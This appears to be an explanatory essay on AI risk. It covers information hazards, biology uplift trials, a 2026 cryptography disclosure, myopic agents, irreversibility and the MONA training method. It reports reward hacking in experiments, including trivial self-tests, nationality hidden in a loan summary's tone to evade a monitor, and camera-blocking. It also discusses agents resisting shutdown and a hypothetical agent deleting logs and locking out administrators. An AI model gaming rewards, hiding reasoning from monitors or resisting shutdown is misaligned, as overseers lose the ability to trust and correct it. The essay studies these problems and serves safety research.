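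Guan and colleagues used an ordinary model and did not test one with myopic training, which might not do as well. If it did, checking that a model is myopic would reveal little about how far ahead a worm built around it could act.

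## Can a single answer disclose something that cannot be taken back?

If a chatbot gives someone a dangerous answer, deleting the conversation does not erase what that person learned. This makes disclosure the clearest kind of irreversible action. The owner of a computer infected with a worm, by contrast, can erase the worm and start again from a clean copy.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a philosophical survey of the harm that knowledge can do, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when it could cause harm or help someone cause it. False information is a separate problem, because a chatbot that invents a chemical reaction may injure whoever tries it but hasn't taught anyone a method that works.

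Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared person can work out alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible helps. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and hearing which ones are worth the effort saves them a long search.

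An AI's answer can create any of these hazards. A filter that screens for technical detail might catch a blueprint but could easily miss a short reply that picks the most promising of twenty published methods. Such a reply can be hazardous even though every fact in it is already on the open internet.

Trying to take information back can also spread it further. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude it is valuable and put more work into it.

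Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because ignorance has dangers of its own and secrecy has often served the people who hold the secrets. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers. A reply about how a poison works may help a poisoner, but far more of the people asking are probably students, worried parents or doctors.

### When several parties know the same thing

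Suppose ten laboratories each learn the same dangerous fact. All of them mean well, and each decides alone whether to publish. Publishing would be a mistake, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of making it. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Each laboratory is right 95% of the time, but the secret gets out 40% of the time because one publication is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, somebody takes the step more often than is best, even if nobody has a bad motive.

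The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed report, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 5%. Deciding jointly would also lower the chance. If publication required six of the ten to agree, independent errors would lead to a mistaken publication only about three times in a million. Following the "principle of conformity" in the paper's title would bring the parties closer to a joint decision, because each would give weight to what the others would do.

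A group that decides jointly what to disclose will block some good disclosures along with the bad ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. Whistleblowers, for instance, usually act against the wishes of the people around them. This seems a fair objection to conformity as a general rule. It is weaker where a disclosure could do great harm, because a laboratory can still publish after waiting a month, but it can't take back what it has published.

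The ten parties could also be ten AI developers whose models receive the same question. Someone looking for a dangerous answer can try every model and needs only one to give it. They can also ask the same model repeatedly. If a model wrongly answers a question once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one answer. A refusal rate of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes, but it may not be enough to keep a secret.

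### How much does one answer contribute?

A person who wants to cause serious harm needs information, but they also have to obtain materials, learn the necessary skills, produce something that works and use it before anyone stops them.

The chance of completing the whole project is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages are complete. An answer that only supplies information raises only one of those chances. The table uses invented numbers to show how much such an answer changes the overall chance. The novice has a 10% chance of success at each of the other four stages, and the expert has a 90% chance. Without AI, either of them finds the information 90% of the time if it is easy to get and 5% of the time if it is rare, but with AI they always get it.

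| Who asks, and for what | Successes per 100,000 attempts without AI | Successes per 100,000 attempts with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy information | 9 | 10 |
| Novice, rare information | 0.5 | 10 |
| Expert, easy information | 59,000 | 65,600 |
| Expert, rare information | 3,300 | 65,600 |

An answer's uplift is how much the AI's help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other sources. The answer multiplies that chance by about 1.1 when the information is easy to find elsewhere and by 20 when it is rare. The multiple is the same for the novice and the expert, but the novice who gets the rare fact still fails 9,999 times in 10,000, while the expert goes from probably failing to probably succeeding.

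In real projects, an AI can also teach skills or explain why an attempt failed. This would raise the chance of success at several stages, though it usually takes many answers. Experiments are needed to find out how much it helps in practice.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

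The participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that used a common laboratory virus and together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

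Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

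People with AI tended to get further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results suggest that AI helped novices modestly and that a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely.

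This is partly because the models made mistakes. They gave good step-by-step guidance for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. A novice may not notice such an error or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells helps a person learn to do it. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

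The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but it was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had also expected AI to more than double the rate. Because so few people succeeded in either group, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

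The trial also covered only part of what a person would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which somebody working alone would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also did not have to combine their results into one complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or finished a whole project independently.

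Newer models may give quite different results. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems already make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and they caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial did favour the AI in one respect, because the models ran without the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) that a member of the public might face.

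Measuring how much late-2026 models help would require another trial. They probably help more, but better text may do little for someone whose main difficulty is keeping cells alive.

### How Anthropic rates its newer models

Developers have to decide which precautions a model needs before anyone can run an eight-week trial with it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

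The two thresholds roughly separate information that is easy to find from information that is rare. If a weapon already exists, somebody has worked out how to make it, and an AI's contribution depends on how well that knowledge is hidden. If the weapon is new, the AI might be the only source. Neither rating measures how likely a particular person is to succeed with the model's help.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

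Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many encryption methods depend on mathematical problems that people have found extremely hard to solve, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) explains. A shortcut for solving one of these problems could let an outsider read private messages or hospital records. The shortcut is just knowledge, so it can spread as easily as any other text.

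Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to these standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

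The companies withheld almost everything an attacker would want. The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

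The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. These talks may have gone on for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a LessWrong repost of an Axios article, dates the private conversations to the summer. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They reportedly had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

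The public learned of the findings in stages. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had heard about it from the United States through classified channels.

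These partial announcements also caused problems. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published an unrelated, purely theoretical attack on newer cryptography, and rumours were already circulating that AI was about to solve a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. More detail might have calmed people, but might also have helped attackers.

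In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data but released the idea. Anyone with a strong model now knows that there is something to find and that two teams found it separately. That makes the search more attractive and suggests a third team could succeed, so secrecy probably offers only temporary protection. The statement acknowledges this, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

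The case for announcing anything is that organisations will not replace their encryption quickly without a reason. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and adds that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a system in use. Waiting keeps the option of publishing later, but it also leaves more data encrypted with the old methods, and the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read in the future.

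How much detail to publish depends on who could be hurt. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two other algorithms, one of them a deliberately weakened version of a common method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could learn from the details at little risk to the public. The December findings, however, concern methods that people rely on now.

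Society can reduce the value of this knowledge by switching to cryptography without the weakness, but the switch will take time. Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Switching also cannot protect a message that somebody has already copied in its old encrypted form. The owner cannot re-encrypt that copy, so whoever holds it could read it if they later learn the method.

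### Many questions or one fact?

The biology trial supports the view that most harmful projects need sustained help. Participants in the AI group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the study, and nearly all still failed to complete the central tasks. A single answer would presumably have helped them much less.

A company that runs a model can notice somebody asking hundreds of related questions over two months. It can close the account or alert the authorities while the person is still struggling with an early stage. By then the model has already disclosed the knowledge, but the harm has not happened. This protection has gaps, because a careful person can spread questions across several services or run an openly available model on their own computer, where no company sees the questions.

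An expert may need only one answer. Bostrom writes that a bare idea may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer. Hong and colleagues expect experts to get more from AI than the novices in their trial did, because experts can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. The trial included no experts, so it can't show how much more. A specialist's single question would also look like ordinary work, so the answer most useful to a dangerous person could be one of the hardest to notice.

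Few experts want to cause mass harm, and those who could complete every other stage can often find a missing fact in the literature or work it out. A single answer therefore makes a large difference only if the fact it supplies is rare. This was strong reassurance when language models mostly repeated what people had already written, but it is weaker now that models have helped find previously unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

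Even then, the other stages matter. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the new discovery, and called it a national security threat. He did not explain why, but using the discovery may take resources that criminals lack. An intelligence agency may already have the specialists, the computers and a store of intercepted messages, in which case it could lack only the method.

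## Does a short-sighted agent have any reason to avoid irreversible steps?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of their cryptographic findings, which left them the option of publishing later. An agent that counts only its next reward would place no value on that option. So the short-sightedness that removes an agent's reason to gather power can also remove a reason to be careful.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterward, because it leads into a trap, a state from which the agent cannot return to good outcomes. The second gives a reward of 0.9 and lets the agent make the same choice again at the next step.

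An agent with a discount factor of 0 compares 1 with 0.9 and enters the trap. An agent with discount factor γ compares 1 with the value of choosing the safe action every time:

0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9/(1 − γ)

This is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.1, so very little foresight is enough. After 100 steps, an agent with a γ of 0.2 has collected 90, while the myopic agent still has 1.

An agent needs more foresight to resist a larger immediate reward. If the trap gave a reward of 5, the agent would need a γ above 0.82 to avoid it. At a γ of 0.9, the safe action is worth 9 in total, so the agent would still choose a trap that gave 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook treatment, lists another possible objective, the long-run average reward per step. An agent with that objective would avoid the trap however large its reward, because a single reward followed by nothing averages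 out to zero.

People who own fisheries face a similar choice. Suppose a stock of fish would sell for 100 today, or yield a catch worth 5 every year if the owner left the rest in the water. An owner who discounts the future by 10% a year values those catches at 50 and sells everything. At 2% a year, they are worth 250 and the owner keeps the fishery. Cropper (1988) explains in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that fishing a species to extinction is usually more profitable when the owner's discount rate exceeds the species' maximum growth rate. But a plentiful stock can be safe even with an impatient owner, and a patient owner may still fish a stock to extinction if it is barely large enough to survive.

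### When does the harm count?

A myopic agent will avoid harm that lowers its reward soon enough. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and causes damage that reduces the reward by 5. Whether the agent takes the action depends on when that loss arrives.

| When the loss arrives | Agent myopic about the step | Agent myopic about the episode | Agent that gives later episodes nearly full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
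| In the same step | Avoids the action | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Later in the same episode | Takes the action | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| After the episode | Takes the action | Takes it | Avoids it |
| Never, because the reward omits the damage | Takes the action | Takes it | Takes it |

If the PocketOS task had ended with a test of the live database, the episode would have included the loss, but probably not the trouble at the rental counters the next morning.

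The myopic agent ignores whether the damage is permanent. If an action gives a reward of 1 but reduces reward by 0.2 at this step and every later one, an agent with a γ of 0 counts only the first 0.2. It values the action at 0.8, even though the damage adds up to 20 over 100 steps.

The bottom row of the table shows a problem with what the reward measures, which more foresight can't fix. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of an agent that breaks furniture because it is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly. Breaking a chair doesn't reduce this agent's reward now or at any later step, so changing the discount factor makes no difference. A longer horizon could even give the agent more reason to break furniture, if crossing the room sooner leaves more time to collect other rewards.

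Unlike breaking a chair, entering a trap deprives the agent of its own future reward. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning reward functions from demonstrations, describes tasks in which an agent can enter trap states, from which it can no longer reach its goal, and notes that these states usually carry no penalty. A far-sighted agent that knows where the traps are will avoid them so that it can still get the reward at the goal. A step-myopic agent with the same knowledge has no reason to avoid them unless the goal is one step away or the designers add a penalty, as *TW-CRL* proposes.

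Foresight can also make an agent more willing to gamble. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe a choice between a safe action that earns 1 every second step and a risky one that may earn 1 at every step. If the risky action fails, the agent is permanently stuck in a state where it earns nothing. If that action has a 60% chance of success, an agent with a γ of 0 compares 1 with 0.6 and chooses the safe action. At a γ of 0.9, the safe action is worth about 5.3 and the risky one 6, so the more far-sighted agent accepts a 40% chance of permanent failure.

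By the paper's own formula, the gamble is better only if its chance of success exceeds 1/(1 + γ), which never happens when γ is 0, although the paper presents this as a fault at every discount factor. The far-sighted agent isn't making a mistake by gambling, since the gamble earns more reward on average. The designers wanted the agent to succeed as reliably as possible, but their reward also favored speed. Voloshin and colleagues solve this by not discounting the time between rewards, which makes the safe action better unless the risky one is certain to work.

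### The value of keeping options open

Unlike the agent in the trap example, a real agent often doesn't know exactly what each action will do, but it may be able to find out by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed economists how to put a value on that chance to learn.

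OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest to explain the idea. The owner knows what the land would earn as a farm but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. Waiting keeps both choices open, while clearing the forest now means that any later discovery of its value comes too late.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that is deciding whether to run a command. Suppose that running it now gains 30, but there is a 20% chance that it also causes a loss of 100 in the next period. On average, acting now is worth:

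30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10

That is better than never acting, which is worth 0. But suppose the agent can wait one period and learn whether the command is harmful. It then runs the command in the 80% of cases where it is safe and drops it in the rest:

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24

Waiting is worth 14 more than the better of the two immediate choices. This difference is the "quasi-option value" in the chapter's title. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

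The gain of 14 from waiting depends on the loss being irreversible. If the agent could undo the damage for 5, acting now would be worth 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 29, and waiting would be a mistake. The agent also has to learn something while it waits, or it would face the same gamble a period later. Even a partly reliable check helps. If it caught half of the harmful cases and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 17.

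An agent that counts only the first period values acting at 30 and waiting at 0, so it acts. It ignores both the later loss of 100 and the later gain from having waited. If the agent gives the second period a weight of γ, acting is worth 30 − 20γ and waiting is worth 24γ, so it waits only if γ is above about 0.68. This threshold is far higher than the one in the trap example.

Moving the loss into the first period doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the designers subtract the expected loss of 20 as soon as the agent acts. The myopic agent still acts, because it now compares 10 for acting with 0 for waiting. The change would stop it from taking an action that was bad on average, but this one is good on average, and waiting is better only because of what the agent might learn. To make the agent wait, the designers would also have to count the value of that learning in its immediate reward.

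An agent whose reward depends only on the current step has no reason to use a step on a check that earns nothing by itself. This matters for the ordinary errors behind many deletions. The PocketOS agent could presumably have checked what the storage volume contained in seconds, which would have been its equivalent of waiting, though nobody knows how far ahead it was looking.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should commit to an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, that means waiting unless the delay costs more than 14. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for extra caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return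 for more later.

Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where acting early may commit money that can't be recovered, while acting late allows irreversible warming. An agent defending a network against a worm as fast as Slammer would be in a similar position, with almost no time to make sure before acting.

Ignoring the value of waiting may also matter less than other errors. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but that estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly mattered considerably more. The same could be true of AI agents. A designer who leaves a serious harm out of the reward has probably made a bigger mistake than one who includes it but gives no credit for waiting.

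### Whose options stay open?

The foresight that helps an agent avoid traps can also lead it to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing its work and letting people switch it off, or 0.9 at every step for carrying on. These are the same rewards as in the trap example, with shutdown in place of the trap. An agent with a γ of 0 finishes and accepts the shutdown, while an agent with a γ above 0.1 keeps going.

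The same pair of effects appears in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Its results suggest that a far-sighted agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. The same preference for keeping options open also tends to make the agent avoid shutdown. Turner and his co-authors conjecture but do not prove that very far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

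In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference that an agent that keeps its options open would disempower people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

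His more technical objection is to how the theorems count options. Shutdown looks unattractive in them partly because it is a single state that leads to no others. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers could make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland, or a capable agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, and counting states would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

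This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as a forecast, but it also applies to the vase. If counting options is weak evidence of whether a particular agent will resist being switched off, it is also weak evidence of whether that agent will spare the vase, and both depend more on the agent's values.

An agent can also keep its own options open by taking away other people's. Suppose an agent manages a company's servers and has goals the company would reject. It might keep backups of everything it needs, while removing the administrators' access and deleting the logs they would use to investigate. It would then have avoided anything it counts as an irreversible loss, though the administrators may be unable to undo what it did.

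Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli study a more cooperative arrangement, in which the agent doesn't yet know its true objective and people will reveal it later. Until then, the agent does best by balancing its current estimate of the objective against its ability to serve whatever objective it receives. They compare the agent to an Uber driver who waits where many different customers might call. This balance gives the agent a reason not to wreck things that people may turn out to care about. The reason disappears when γ is 0, because every way of behaving before the objective arrives then counts as equally good. They also warn that, even with foresight, an agent that protects its own ability to act may stop people from correcting it or go where they can't easily reach it.

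Another approach is to have the agent protect people's ability to act instead of its own. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to do this without first working out what the person wants. Earlier methods of this kind measured a person's ability to influence events only one step ahead. The paper describes this as a key limitation and introduces a method that looks several steps ahead. A one-step measure could easily miss an action that leaves someone able to act now but not later.

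A myopic agent does not consider lasting effects, so someone or something else has to recognise the danger before the agent acts, either through the reward or through an outside check. In the two-period example, an overseer who understood the risk could make the agent wait by scoring waiting at 24 and acting at 10. A penalty of more than 30 for side effects would also make it wait, but the designers would have to lift the penalty once the command proved safe, or the agent would never run it. An outside check could hold the command until someone had found out whether it was harmful, and this would work at any discount factor.

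## What does myopic training remove, and what does it leave?

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues published in January 2025, makes recognizing danger part of the reward. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a research team or another AI model.

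Single-step reward hacks, such as a chatbot's flattery, need only one undesired action. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do what the sensor would have caught.

Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks much harder to catch. An early step can spoil the evidence an overseer needs to judge later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no person has seen before. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder until the game showed it was brilliant. Go has exact rules for winning, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When a reward only roughly measures what people want, an overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy with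 a high score is brilliant or is exploiting the measure.

### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … MONA keeps the reward for the current action, r₀, and replaces everything after it with the overseer's approval, A₀:

r₀ + A₀

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for booking a restaurant table, but must first open the booking page, which earns nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, ordinary training assigns opening the page a value of 9, because it passes credit back from the booking. Myopic training without approval would assign it 0. Under MONA, an overseer who expects opening the page to lead to a booking can also give it 9.

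The two methods differ if the agent finds a way to fake the confirmation. Ordinary training then rewards whichever earlier step made the fake possible. Under MONA, that earlier step earns approval only if it looked useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. Their diagram has arrows from each action to whatever it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state that its action immediately produces, the reward for that step and the approval.

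The agent can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also describes what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the trained model acquires. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in their post on the method: an agent thinks about its own goals and picks a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training would not encourage this, but it might not prevent it.

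An agent may also carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the hack's first half scores well by itself. The paper includes a made-up problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Because such cases exist, the researchers could not prove that a shorter horizon rules out any particular class of hacks. They think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than ones an agent has searched for, which seems reasonable.

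How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. If the overseer rated each move by how well a perfect player would do from there, the agent would learn the best possible strategy. If the ratings assumed a human expert instead, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained this way would probably never learn AlphaGo's Move 37, because no overseer would have seen the point of it.

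### What the experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same feedback for both methods. Only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Two of the tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model.

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered the problem badly. It then wrote a program and earned reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward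 but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back. It was not rewarded for writing thorough tests, but it no longer gained anything from writing bad ones.

The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging applicants by their finances gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

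After ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly, which should have been impossible without knowing nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model conveyed nationality through its tone. For a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it noted a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English woman, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score stayed close to the 70% that the finances allowed, whichever nationality the application gave.

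In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. If so, a model may learn to hide its reasoning even when nobody punishes it for being open.

In the third task, the agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent earned 1 for each box, so it could double its reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA team's released data. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

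The agent hacked more often as the researchers let it plan further ahead. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began to hack only if it could plan even further ahead. MONA also trained hacking out of an agent that had started by hacking every time, so it can remove the behavior as well as prevent an agent from discovering it.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but the researchers designed the tasks to make hacking easy to provoke and detect. They say they tried more realistic settings and found it very hard to train language models over many steps. They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents did not settle into collusion under ordinary training or MONA, so the game could not test whether MONA prevents it. In the camera task, the approval came from a program that already had a correct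 method for doing the job, which few real overseers will have.

### Can the overseer look ahead safely?

Approval has to depend on whether an action seems useful, not on what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each summary to a fixed model, letting that model make the loan decision, and using the result as the approval. Training was still myopic, but the hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed model to the right answer.

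Letting a better predictor make the forecast can fail in a similar way. If the overseer ran a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it. At the extreme, an overseer could run the whole task in the real world and score each action by the result, but that would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next.

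Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that this kind of foresight would be both hard to provide and less safe than it looked. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can reward or penalise the agent based on the reply, while myopic training has to score the email before anyone knows how the recipient will respond. To train a Go program this way, an overseer would have to understand the merits of every move, which Ngo thought would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

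He also pointed out that anyone can convert approval scores into ordinary rewards that favour the same actions. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, the matching reward subtracts the discounted approval for the best action in the next situation:

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

In the restaurant example, the approval is 9 for opening the page and 10 for making the booking. The reward for opening the page is then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the reward for the booking is 10, since nothing follows it, which matches the ordinary rewards from the start of the example. Long-term planning may therefore be just as useful to an agent that wants high approval as to one that wants those rewards, because the first agent has to work out which actions the overseer expects to lead to reward.

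Ngo's other main worry was manipulation. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. The overseer has to predict the rest of the book to judge the opening paragraph, and might be swayed by the propaganda it predicts. An overseer that can't predict in such detail would be safe from this manipulation, but it also couldn't reward other plans that depend on detail, such as making the particular bolts that a rocket will need months later.

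Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic thinking. He defended the training by arguing that a small error in an ordinary reward can encourage a catastrophe, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. He cited a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to go in circles for points. A person scoring each move would not have approved of the circling. Shah also expected AI help to keep overseers more capable than the agents they train.

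The later experiments partly support both of them. In the coding and loan tasks, the same feedback led to different behaviour depending on whether training passed rewards back to earlier actions, so myopia made a difference when the feedback was simple and imperfect. These results don't contradict Ngo's conversion, which changes the rewards first. The fixed-model test favours Ngo, since the hacking returned when approval closely tracked outcomes.

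Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about what happens after the episode, even if the episodes are short. This could apply to MONA when an overseer rewards each step for its expected long-term usefulness.

### What has happened since 2025?

Heath tried replacing the ideal overseer in the camera task with one that had to learn its job. Two simple models estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

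That result is hard to interpret because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most versions only once. Longer training might have restored the useful behaviour or brought back the hacking.

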